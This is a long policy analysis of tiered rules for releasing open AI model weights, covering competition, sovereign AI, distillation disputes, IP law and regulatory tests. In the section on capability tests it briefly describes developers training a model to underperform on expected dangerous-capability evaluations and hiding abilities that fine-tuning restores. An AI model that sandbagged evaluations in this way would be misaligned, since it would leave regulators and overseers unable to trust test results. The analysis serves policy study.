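Nathan Lambert and the writer Kevin Xu made the general case against a ban in June 2026, a week after the order to Anthropic. Writing in Interconnects, they credit open-source software with letting students learn to program without paying large corporations, giving founders free tools (the first version of Facebook ran entirely on them) and breaking the Windows monopoly through Linux. They see open weights as the only counterweight to a "duopoly" of Anthropic and OpenAI, and complain that Anthropic made its most advanced model less capable whenever somebody used it to improve another company's model. They argue that if America regulated open models because of China, the rest of the world would adopt Chinese ones.

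Parts of this are exaggerated. Google also sells frontier models, so there is no duopoly. Lambert and Xu also compare AI too loosely with software when they write that openness makes it safer because many people can find and fix the bugs. That is true of the software that runs a model, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights line by line as a programmer reads source code.

The argument from competition doesn't depend on the comparison. AISI's tests suggested that an open model can do some of a closed one's work for a small fraction of the price. Customers with that alternative can refuse a price rise. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* adds that if two or three laboratories ran most of the world's AI, they would also dominate the market for chips, electricity and skilled staff. Foundation Capital invests in start-ups, which benefit from cheap models, but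 the concern is reasonable.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules which penalise open weights would favour closed systems. Even a neutral rule could have this effect. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, and a closed rival must each spend $2 million on a safety review. The rival can recover the money from subscriptions. Alder gives its model away and sells API access, but any cloud company can download the same weights and sell the same service without paying for the review. Alder may therefore decide not to publish its weights.

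Competition can also be a reason for restricting some weights. In an August 2026 article, CNAS argues that the spread of Chinese models among American firms is displacing American open-source developers. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that the leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support. A restriction that cut American customers off from Kimi would help an open developer if they switched to Reflection's open model. But the committee also found that the United States has no open alternative at the price and performance buyers want, so for now many customers would probably switch to closed models.

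### Which uses need the strongest models?

Supporters of tiers can reply that most of these benefits would remain if strict rules applied to only a few models. Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release as a form of "responsible openness", and Amodei would exempt models from start-ups and universities entirely. This argument is strong for many uses of weights.

Many uses of open models don't require the most capable ones. Singapore's language model is built on a base model roughly one-ninetieth the size of Kimi K3, and Ticino's translator is good enough despite being below the frontier. Hedlin notes that some open models are small enough for a personal device, and anyone who wants to work offline on a laptop has to use one of those anyway. Most research on model internals can also use small models, but research on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models cannot. A government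 could give selected laboratories access for that research, though it would then be choosing who may do it.

Other uses depend on the best weights available. The House committees cite near-frontier performance as one reason for American adoption, and a coding tool built on a much weaker model would lose customers to its closed competitors. An open model holds down prices only for work it can do, so a small model that can sort email does not hold down the price of frontier work. Security teams that want to test their own networks privately also need a model about as good as the attackers'.

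A ban on publishing the largest models wouldn't necessarily stop developers from publishing small ones. Developers often make a small model by distilling a large one of their own, so Alder could keep its frontier model private and still publish a small model distilled from it. It might have less reason to publish the small model, though, since the publicity comes mostly from the frontier model.

In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) fears that policy could turn open models into a "permanent second class citizen". A strict top tier would do roughly that, even if it covered only five models a year, because no open model could then catch up with the closed ones. How serious this loss would be depends on how far behind the open models would be. For example, a year-old model is fine for translation but poor for a business that competes on coding.

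The top tier may also cover more models over time. Singapore's laptop model is about 20 times as large as GPT-2, which OpenAI at first considered too risky to publish in full. If a law had set its threshold at the size of GPT-2, it would now cover nearly every useful language model, including those that the reply would leave alone.

### Countries that build on foreign weights

Governments outside the United States and China have the most at stake in decisions they don't make. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines what China's draft export controls could mean for these governments' AI sovereignty, their ability to run AI without depending on other countries. CNAS also keeps an index of government-backed projects with that aim, and by mid-2026 it had counted 184 in 67 countries.

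Most of the recent projects build data centres or give people access to computing power, so the total is a poor measure of how much governments use open weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a May 2026 essay by Pablo Chavez, a co-author of the index, gives narrower figures. In January the index contained 50 language model projects, 40 of which disclosed how they were made. Of those 40, governments built 17 from scratch, 19 on existing open weights, and 4 using both approaches. The 23 projects that used existing weights named base models 36 times, because some used several. Llama appeared 14 times, France's Mistral 7, Google's Gemma 6 and Qwen 5.

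These numbers count projects, not users, so a model that a ministry announced and then abandoned counts as much as a popular one. They do show that American weights still matter more to other governments than the attention to China suggests. By mid-2026, three-fifths of the foreign base models were American, according to CNAS. But Qwen, which had been used in only one project before 2025, was used in one more each quarter that year. One of these was K2-Think, a flagship model from the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner in AI. Chavez estimated that if this pace continued, Chinese weights could account for about a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027.

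Companies can withhold model weights even when no law requires it. Consensus Drift notes that Meta judged its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba was signalling a more closed approach to Qwen. Meta later planned to publish the weights of a successor. That would help people who build on its models, but it does little to make the supply of open weights predictable.

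More countries are training their own models. By mid-2026, about 40% of the national models in the index had been trained from scratch, because governments feared that foreign providers might cut them off. All of these models lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights. A poor country that can't get foreign weights often has to use a much weaker model or somebody else's API.

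Losing access to future weights is less sudden than losing an API. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Singapore could keep using and improving the copy it has, but it would miss the next generation and fall further behind each year. It could also switch to another developer's model, as it did when it left Llama, though it would have to repeat much of the training. The most harm would come if China and the United States both restricted their strongest models, because governments would then have few good models to build on.

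The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) suggests that a Chinese cutoff could be even more devastating for start-ups and research institutions abroad than for China's own AI industry. That may be true of an actual cutoff, but the October draft is much milder. Open releases would get a licence automatically, and a model the size of Singapore's base model would need one only if it ranked among the world's top ten.

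The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that uncritical European use of Chinese open weights replaces one dependency with another. The new dependency is less severe, since a supplier of weights can't shut down a hospital's model overnight. But a European firm that has built its products around Qwen still depends on Alibaba and Beijing to keep releasing it. CNAS argues that even close allies won't accept full dependence on American AI, so the United States should make access to it more predictable.

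### How the cost changes with the rule

Suppose Alder's country is deciding what to do about its frontier model. The table compares the costs of four possible rules, assuming everyone obeys them.

| Rule | Users at home | Users abroad | Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Get the weights at once | Get the weights at once | Spends staff time and discloses some information |
| Review, then approval | Wait for the weights | Wait for the weights | Loses time, but can sell API access meanwhile if the rule allows |
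| Domestic-only release | Get the weights | Get API access at most | Loses foreign users' improvements and publicity |
| Ban on publication | Get API access at most | Get API access at most | Loses all outside improvements, but keeps its API sales |

Registration is a small burden as long as officials ask only for information Alder already has and don't use the filing to delay a release. The burden of a review depends mostly on its length. If the best open models trail closed ones by five months and every open developer must wait two months for approval, users of open weights will be seven months behind the best closed models. If only Alder's country requires a review, foreign competitors gain a two-month head start, and some customers will have built their products on another model by the time Alder's comes out. A fixed deadline would help, because Alder could apply early and tell customers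 when to expect the weights.

Domestic-only release mainly harms people abroad, such as those working on the language projects in Uganda and Thailand, which makes it attractive to a government that answers only to its own citizens.

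## How do intellectual property claims bear on release?

Some arguments for restricting open weights concern ownership more than danger or cost. People use the word "theft" for three complaints: that valuable technology is leaving the country, that Chinese open models contain abilities taken from American ones, and that others misuse weights a developer has published. The remedies for these complaints differ, and few involve stopping a release.

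### When the owner gives the weights away

Theft means taking something without the owner's consent. Moonshot consented to downloads of Kimi K3 when it published the weights, so downloading them was not theft. The Chinese government might still have wanted to keep the weights in China to protect a national lead, but that is an argument for export controls, which apply whether or not the exporter owns the technology. For example, Manus and other AI start-ups took their own technology with them when they moved abroad, and in 2026 China investigated whether they had broken export control laws, according to The Straits Times.

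This distinction could blur if China treated any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence, an idea Reuters attributed to Chinese officials in July 2026. Reuters relied on one anonymous source for this and did not explain what would count as a leak.

On an ordinary reading, the offence would cover an engineer who sells unreleased weights to a foreign rival, but not a company that publishes its own. It could coexist with open release, since Moonshot could give away its weights while the law protected its training code. It could also help enforce domestic-only release by punishing a user who sent the files abroad. But if officials treated an owner's unapproved publication as a leak, the offence would act as a ban on publication, and developers would need to know in advance which models it covered.

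The case for keeping technology within a country is stronger for unpublished training methods than for weights, and China's October draft fits this view because it treats open releases leniently. For weights, the argument could support domestic-only release if a country had a lead that foreigners could not soon match and valued that lead more than foreign adoption. It does not support withholding weights from domestic users, except to prevent leaks.

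### The distillation dispute

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called this "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. The companies allegedly spread their requests across many accounts, cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection.

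US intelligence agencies also accused Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026). They accused MiniMax of extracting models' chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many American developers hide. They also wrote that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for its training cost leaves out the cost of data it acquired through malicious distillation.

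China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on its claims. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) object that the agencies provided no evidence. The agencies did give many details, but outsiders would need the account records to check them. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that she did not address the allegations against individual companies.

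Chinese officials had been less dismissive in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They made no firm commitments.

### How much distillation explains

The same US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, however, found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

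The best public figures come from Anthropic, which reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that these exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even a third of that total far exceeds the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training its R1 model.

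The comparison is misleading because the companies' shares of the exchanges were far from equal. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) reports 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. If the exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek got between about 1.4 and 3.6 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. Yet its models are among China's strongest, so Sokhansanj suggests that distillation may matter less than US policymakers think. However, Anthropic could count only the campaigns it had detected on its own service, and the September allegations against DeepSeek are much broader.

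CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't put this much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but it doesn't show that distillation is the main cause of their progress. To measure its contribution directly, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the data. Test scores can't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, but that may be because those skills are easier to distil or because Chinese developers concentrated on useful skills.

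### Could distillation justify blocking a release?

The best argument for blocking the release of a distilled model is that nobody can undo the publication of its weights, whereas a court could in principle order a developer to stop selling access to a closed model. An American laboratory with a valid claim would therefore want a court order before the weights are published.

It would struggle to establish that claim under current American law. Sokhansanj rules out copyright because distillation does not copy the model's code, and because text that a model generates without enough human authorship has no copyright. He considers patents a poor fit because collecting a model's answers does not in itself use a patented method. Trade secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get ordinary answers from Claude.

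Sokhansanj accepts that a trade secret claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained hidden reasoning, but in July he saw no evidence that they had. The September allegation against MiniMax is roughly of this kind. If American officials could prove it, a laboratory might have a better case against MiniMax than Sokhansanj expected, though not necessarily against the other five companies.

Many distillers also break the provider's terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' outputs to develop competing models. A breach may let the provider close the account or sue, but it does not usually violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, that law mostly covers entering parts of a computer system that are off limits to the user, not misusing information the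 user is allowed to see. Sokhansanj thinks it could still apply to a company that returns through false accounts after the provider has cut it off. Even then, the offence would be the deception, and publishing the finished model would not necessarily be illegal.

To justify blocking a particular model because of distillation, a government should have to prove all of the following:

1. The developer, or someone acting for it, made the requests.
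2. It obtained the answers unlawfully and did not merely breach the terms of service.
3. It used the answers to train this model.
4. They made a substantial difference to what the model can do.

Account records could show who made the requests and how. Proving that the answers went into a particular model would probably require the developer's own training records, and measuring their effect would require something like the double training run that CNAS describes. The public evidence against Kimi K3 falls well short of this. Fable 5 was still new in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, so Moonshot could presumably have used Fable 5 only late in training.

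Even with better proof, distillation would be as poor a basis for release tiers as country of origin, because neither shows how dangerous a model is. If officials worry that distillation spreads hacking skills, they can test models for those skills, whatever their source. Registration forms could reasonably ask developers where their training data came from, but an accusation of distillation does not justify a review, domestic-only release or a ban for a whole class of models. Penalties on the companies responsible fit better. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in April 2026, takes that approach and includes sanctions.

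### What the developer still owns

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, publishes its frontier model and a rival sells a product built on it. Whether Alder has a legal claim depends on what each area of law protects.

| Law | What it can protect in a model | After Alder publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Code and other human expression, but perhaps not the weights | Any copyright continues, subject to the licence |
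| Patent | An invention that Alder has disclosed and patented, such as a training method | The patent continues, subject to the licence |
| Trade secret | Valuable information that Alder keeps confidential | Protection ends for the weights but can continue for unpublished data and methods |
| Contract | Whatever the parties agreed | The licence binds those who accepted it |

It is uncertain whether copyright covers model weights, because no person writes them. *人工智能3.0*, a collection by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, explains this using the equation *y = ax + b*. In ordinary software, a programmer chooses the values of *a* and *b*, whereas in a model, people choose the form of the equation and the computer finds *a* and *b* by training on examples. Copyright protects human expression, so the firm considers the claim to these values weak, and the claim to the model's structure, which people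 design and write in code, somewhat stronger.

A patent gives its owner exclusive rights for a limited time in return for publicly disclosing the invention. Zhong Lun suggests that developers patent the general method but keep details such as exact settings and training data secret, since including them would narrow the patent and make it easier to avoid.

Many companies therefore rely on trade secrets. *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (吴 and 郑, 2026) explains that this protection arises automatically, covers many kinds of information and does not require disclosure. In China, the information must be unknown to the public and commercially valuable, and its owner must take steps to keep it confidential. Once anyone can download Alder's weights, they are no longer unknown to the public and no longer qualify.

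### The comic filter case

The leading Chinese case on copying a model's weights was decided under unfair competition law. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, offered a filter that turned users' photos and videos into comic-style images. To build it, the company hired artists to draw comic versions of more than 50,000 photos. It then changed the structure of CycleGAN, an open-source model, and trained it on the pairs of photos and drawings. A rival app, B612, later launched a similar filter, and Douyin sued its operator, Yiruike, for 5 million yuan in damages plus costs.

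The same photo produced similar results in both apps but clearly different ones in other companies' filters. Experts found that the two models differed only in small details, and thought it unlikely that the companies had designed them independently. Yiruike could not produce enough evidence that it had developed its own model.

The trial court rejected Douyin's copyright claim because it held that training the model produced a tool rather than a work. But it ruled for Douyin under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause on business ethics. On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld that ruling. It found that Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained a competitive advantage from it, and that Yiruike had used the model's structure and parameters without permission. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* presents the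 appeal ruling as also denying copyright protection, but Zhong Lun explains that neither side had appealed on copyright and the higher court did not consider it.

Trade secret law might not have helped Douyin. Experts said a skilled person could extract the model from the app and decrypt it, and Chinese law generally allows such reverse engineering. The unfair competition ruling therefore protects developers who distribute a model inside a product without offering its weights to the public. In September 2025, the Supreme People's Court included a case about AI model weights, apparently this one, in a list meant to guide other courts, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*.

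The ruling would be harder to use against distillation, because the experts could compare the structure and parameters of the two filters, while a distilled model has its own weights and often its own structure. Yiruike also argued that Douyin did not deserve protection because it had trained on unlawfully obtained photos. Both courts rejected this argument, and the higher court did so because Yiruike had not shown that the photos were directly connected to the structure and parameters it had copied. A Chinese developer accused of distillation might therefore keep some rights in its model even if it had obtained some of its training data improperly.

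### What an open licence can forbid

The comic filter ruling does little for Alder if Alder has published its weights under the MIT licence, because the licence lets its rival use them. Stricter licences can forbid particular uses, require users to credit the developer or make large companies negotiate a separate agreement. *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* argues that the terms of many open-weight releases depart from the spirit of traditional open source.

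How widely such terms apply depends partly on whether Alder holds copyright in its weights, which is legally unsettled. If it does, anyone who copies the weights needs its permission, so the conditions apply even to someone who got the files from a friend. If it doesn't, the licence may be only a contract, and someone who got the files from a friend may never have agreed to it.

Zhong Lun asks whether breaking an open licence could also count as unfair competition in China. That argument might help Alder against a rival that never accepted the terms, but none of the court rulings the firm discusses settles the question. The argument would be useless against a criminal gang or a foreign army, because the Beijing court relied on Douyin and Yiruike being competitors.

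None of these rights supports a release tier, because they let a developer decide what happens to its work, including whether to publish its weights. The owner does have a good reason to stop a release when somebody else is about to publish weights that they leaked or copied. A court can order that person not to upload the model without restricting other developers whose models are just as capable.

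## How would a regulator decide which tier a model belongs in?

Officials need a test they can apply before the weights are uploaded and that someone other than the developer can check. Developers need to be able to predict the result, ideally before they pay for training. The table compares five candidate tests.

| Test | What it measures | Who can check it | How a developer could get round it | How it ages |
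|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | An auditor with the training records | Underreport, split up the training or distil a larger model | Badly, because training keeps getting more efficient |
| Parameter count | Number of weights | Anyone with the files | Train a smaller model for longer, or trim one to just below the line | Badly, because small models keep improving |
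| Dangerous capability | Results on tests of hacking, biology and so on | A skilled tester with early access | Hide an ability that fine-tuning can bring back | Fairly well, if testers replace tests that have become too easy |
| Subject matter or training data | What the model is for, or what it learned from | An auditor with the training data | Describe a specialised model as a general one | Well for narrow models, badly for general ones |
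| Distance from the best public model | Ability compared with models already available | A skilled tester with both models | Wait for a rival to go first, or advance in small steps | Updates itself, but accepts more danger after each release |

### Training compute

The arguments for using compute to assign tiers are mostly practical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as an indirect measure of risk that is objective and lets governments act before dangerous abilities appear. Alder, the imaginary developer, would know its model's likely tier before training.

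The usual approximation is:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its guess. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Only active parameters count because many recent models are made up of many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. According to Moonshot's report *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so 104 billion parameters are active.

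Outsiders had guessed much lower. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, written before Moonshot released the weights, estimated 50 billion, and a LessWrong discussion, *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, used 65 billion. The table shows what each figure implies, assuming Moonshot trained the model on 30 trillion tokens.

| Active parameters | Training compute | Compared with a 10²⁵ line |
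|---|---|---|
| 50 billion (early estimate) | 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Under |
| 65 billion (LessWrong) | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Over |
| 104 billion (Moonshot) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Over |

According to Latent Space's *Much ado about Open Weights* (2026), Moonshot's report omits the number of training tokens, so outsiders can't be sure how much compute Kimi K3's training used. With 104 billion active parameters, the model would cross 10²⁵ FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ at about 160 trillion. Moonshot trained the previous model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, which would have left Kimi K3 just under the lower threshold. The approximation leaves out later training, such as the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to carry out long tasks, so the true total is higher. Even so, Kimi K3 probably falls well short of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in China's October draft while easily passing the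 draft's other threshold of 2 trillion parameters.

Compute can also rank models in the wrong order. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took about twice as much compute to train as the estimate for Kimi K3, mainly because it uses all its weights for every token. A regulator with a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore review the older Llama model but not Kimi K3.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing rules rely on compute figures that developers report, and that no government has an independent technical way to check them. A developer could understate the compute used in a training run or leave a run out. It could also stay under a compute threshold without misreporting anything by distilling a larger model, since training the smaller model may take little compute. A law could count the larger model's training compute as well, but the developer may not know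 that figure if the model belongs to someone else.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. The same paper estimates that training compute for frontier models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at ten times the compute of today's largest run would cover the leading models in about 20 months. Meanwhile, more efficient training lets capable models stay below it. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 used compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, so a result that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP might now need about 4 × 10²⁵. Officials can change a threshold, and the European Commission can change the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold without taking a new law through Parliament. But officials can't tell from compute figures alone whether to raise or lower a threshold.

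Proposals for international agreements differ widely on where to set a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name thresholds. The strictest would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and the most permissive above 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference. These limits apply to training rather than release, but a regulator setting release tiers would face the same uncertainty. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers support compute thresholds, some consider them a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside other measures.

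A compute figure also leaves out what happens after training. The same weights can do more if a user gives the model more time to reason or more attempts at a task. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold rules it examines attaches any duty to this kind of computing, but that thresholds are still useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look. That seems right, since a developer can calculate the figure in a minute and a proper safety test takes weeks.

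### Parameter count

Of the five measures, parameter count is the easiest to verify. An official or a suspicious rival with the files can count the weights in minutes. But the law has to specify whether it means total or active parameters, because a model like Kimi K3 has 27 times as many total parameters as active ones.

Özcan and colleagues still regard size as a rough proxy for ability. They found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, and models that different in size are unlikely to pose the same risks.

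Size is much less helpful for comparing models whose sizes are within a factor of ten of each other. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical know-how and troubleshooting behind dangerous biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The trillion-parameter Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters. A line at 500 billion parameters would have put these two models in different tiers.

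Models of a given size also become more capable each year. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares three of DeepSeek's base models, which are models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The newest has 552 billion parameters and performed about as well as V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek credits better training data as well as the model's design. If other developers could achieve the same reduction in size, a model that needed 2 trillion parameters under the older methods would soon need only about 700 billion, and would fall below a 2-trillion-parameter threshold.

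A developer that wanted to stay under the threshold could plan for a model of 1.9 trillion parameters from the start. It might also remove some little-used experts from a finished model and publish the rest, losing only a little performance. Both methods are hard to punish because neither involves lying.

### Dangerous capability and Liu's objection

Tests for dangerous abilities come closest to measuring what officials care about. If they worry that a model could break into a hospital's network, testers can build a simulated one and see whether the model gets in. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart already run such tests, as the results for Kimi K3 showed.

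However, the tests need scarce staff, expensive computing and access to the model before release. Someone also has to decide which tier a result implies. Kimi K3 completed an attack on an undefended network in one of ten attempts, and it isn't obvious whether a 10% success rate calls for a review or a ban. Tests also become less useful as models improve. In the biology test that OpenAI used for gpt-oss, the best models were already within five percentage points of the estimated score for human experts, so the test will soon be unable to distinguish very good models from exceptional ones.

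A developer could cheat by training its model to do badly on the tests it expects. Officials could make this harder by keeping some tasks secret, but the developer would then have more trouble predicting the model's tier or contesting the result.

Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on the Qwen language models, said at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on November 3, 2026, that the industry has often graded models by their ability. This has a blind spot, he said, because "we may overlook the model's potential", according to the news site 浙江在线. He also argued that limits on the model alone can't remove the risk at its source, so laws, industry norms and infrastructure are also needed.

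Liu presumably meant abilities that a model does not show when tested but could acquire later. The jump in hacking ability from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro supports his point.

Testers can look for the potential directly by fine-tuning the model on dangerous material, connecting it to search engines and hacking software, letting it make many attempts, and grading the strongest version they produce. OpenAI did some of this with gpt-oss. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for grading access to AI systems, likewise treats whether safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning as the test that matters for any open-weight release.

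This reply only partly succeeds. Testers can find what a model could become with the methods and money they have, but Moonshot used far more computing power to improve Kimi K3 than a public agency is likely to use on one assessment. Attackers in 2028 will also have methods that are unknown today. An agency could allow for this by moving a model up a tier if its strongest tested version comes close to the threshold for the next tier, though some harmless releases would then face an unnecessary review. Liu's objection is therefore a better argument for stricter grading than for abandoning grading.

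### Subject matter and training data

A regulator can also consider a model's purpose or training data. This makes most sense for specialised models. A developer who trains a model on virus genomes knows that the subject is sensitive, and an official can see why the model deserves attention without running a benchmark.

The test also covers models that are far too small to meet other thresholds, such as the generators that people use to make sexual images of children. To show how small these generators are, NTIA cited Stable Diffusion 3, whose models then ranged from 800 million to 8 billion parameters.

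Sorting models by purpose works badly for general models, which are trained on internet data covering many subjects. A large language model may answer virology questions better than a small virology model, even if its developer never thought about the subject. Sorting by purpose is also difficult when one skill has two uses. A strong coding model can both write malicious code and discover vulnerabilities, and China's draft puts these uses on different lists.

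Checking the answer is also difficult without the training data. A developer that describes its model as a "general scientific assistant" may be telling the truth, or may have trained it mostly on pathogens. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would have developers declare a system's purpose and let the regulator audit the declaration. The auditor of a closed model could also compare the declared purpose with what customers do, but anyone who downloads an open model's weights can use them for something else, so its declaration describes only what the developer intended.

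This test can also provide evidence in favour of a developer that filtered its training data. If Alder can show that it removed dangerous biology from the data before training, officials have some reason to put the model in a lower tier for biological risk. They should still test it, because the best evidence that filtering works comes from models far smaller than today's largest.

### Distance from the best public model

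The remaining test follows from the idea of marginal risk and compares the new model with existing ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would base the scrutiny of an open release on how it compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing beforehand, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring afterwards, while one that equals them would go through standard tests. Most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines, according to the framework.

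A model's tier depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. Open models trailed the closed frontier throughout 2026, so a tier for open models that exceed that frontier would have been empty all year. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would not have received the most intensive scrutiny, even though each gave the public abilities that no earlier open model had. If the aim is to prevent misuse, a better baseline is the best model whose weights are already public, adjusted for the help attackers can get from closed models in practice. DeepSeek's internal policy uses both baselines.

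Either baseline changes quickly. In July 2026, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the gap between open and closed models, or between Chinese and American ones, was perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. The baseline may change during a two-month review, so officials would have to repeat the comparison just before they decide.

A relative test also gives Alder a reason to wait for a rival to publish, if the first to publish faces a long review and the second faces none. The delay may be useful if everyone waits, but a developer abroad may not be subject to the rule. Developers could also advance in small steps. If each new model were only 5% more capable than the last public one, no single release would add much danger, but fourteen of them would roughly double the capability available to everyone. A regulator that compared each model only with the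 last one would approve them all. It also needs an absolute limit, above which a model stays in the top tier however close the nearest rival is.

China's proposed top-ten condition is also a relative test, but it ranks models by general benchmarks rather than by how dangerous they are. It would always cover exactly ten models, even if all ten were harmless or the eleventh were also dangerous.

### Using several tests in order

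These tests are more useful in combination because they suit different stages. Compute and parameter count are easy to measure, so a regulator can use them to decide which developers must submit a model for testing. It can also require testing for small models in a short list of sensitive fields. It can then set the tier using capability tests, including tests of fine-tuned versions, and decide how long the restriction lasts by comparing the model with public ones. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* suggests combining compute with evaluation results in this way, and says the combination might work better than either measure alone.

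Under this arrangement, setting the compute threshold wrong does less damage. If it is too low, some harmless models are tested and pass. If it is too high, dangerous models below it are never tested, so it is better to set the threshold low and keep the initial test short.

### The levels in *Beyond the Binary*

Özcan and colleagues base their scheme on demonstrated safety and set no threshold in FLOP or parameters. They describe four ways to handle a model but don't number them as levels.

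| Level | What people outside the company get | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone can download the weights | The evidence shows that release is sufficiently safe, as they expect for most systems |
| Verified access | Credentialed researchers can download the weights | A frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value |
| Sandbox | Researchers can work with the model but can't take the weights | Research is worthwhile but handing over the weights is too risky |
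| No release | Nothing | The developer can't show that release would be safe |

Under the scheme, a regulator would look at the same kinds of evidence for every tier and use the results to decide how openly the model could be released. Evaluators would test what the model can do in specific threat scenarios, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Developers would follow the latest standards for risk assessment, and the paper recommends the safety case, a format that Britain's AI Security Institute has promoted. A safety case consists of a precise claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them.

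In its safety case, Alder might claim that its mid-tier model gives a trained biologist no significant help in making a pathogen, even after fine-tuning. Its evidence could include a laboratory trial and a test of the fine-tuned model. Alder would have to explain why a trial with 50 biologists is enough to draw conclusions about everyone who might download the model, and a reviewer could dispute that step even if the data were perfect. A safety case also puts the burden of proof on Alder, which must show that the danger is acceptably small, whereas under an ordinary capability test it gets open release unless testers find a danger. For biology, where there is little evidence of either danger or safety, the two approaches could put the same model in different tiers.

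The paper is less clear about who makes the decision. It proposes that AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and biosecurity. The institutes could work with national security agencies so that classified information can inform the tests. Governments would regulate and enforce, while developers would prepare for staged release and run the restricted access. But the paper doesn't say which body would receive Alder's safety case and approve or reject it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* gives that job to a regulator, which would assign the tier and audit the evidence behind it.

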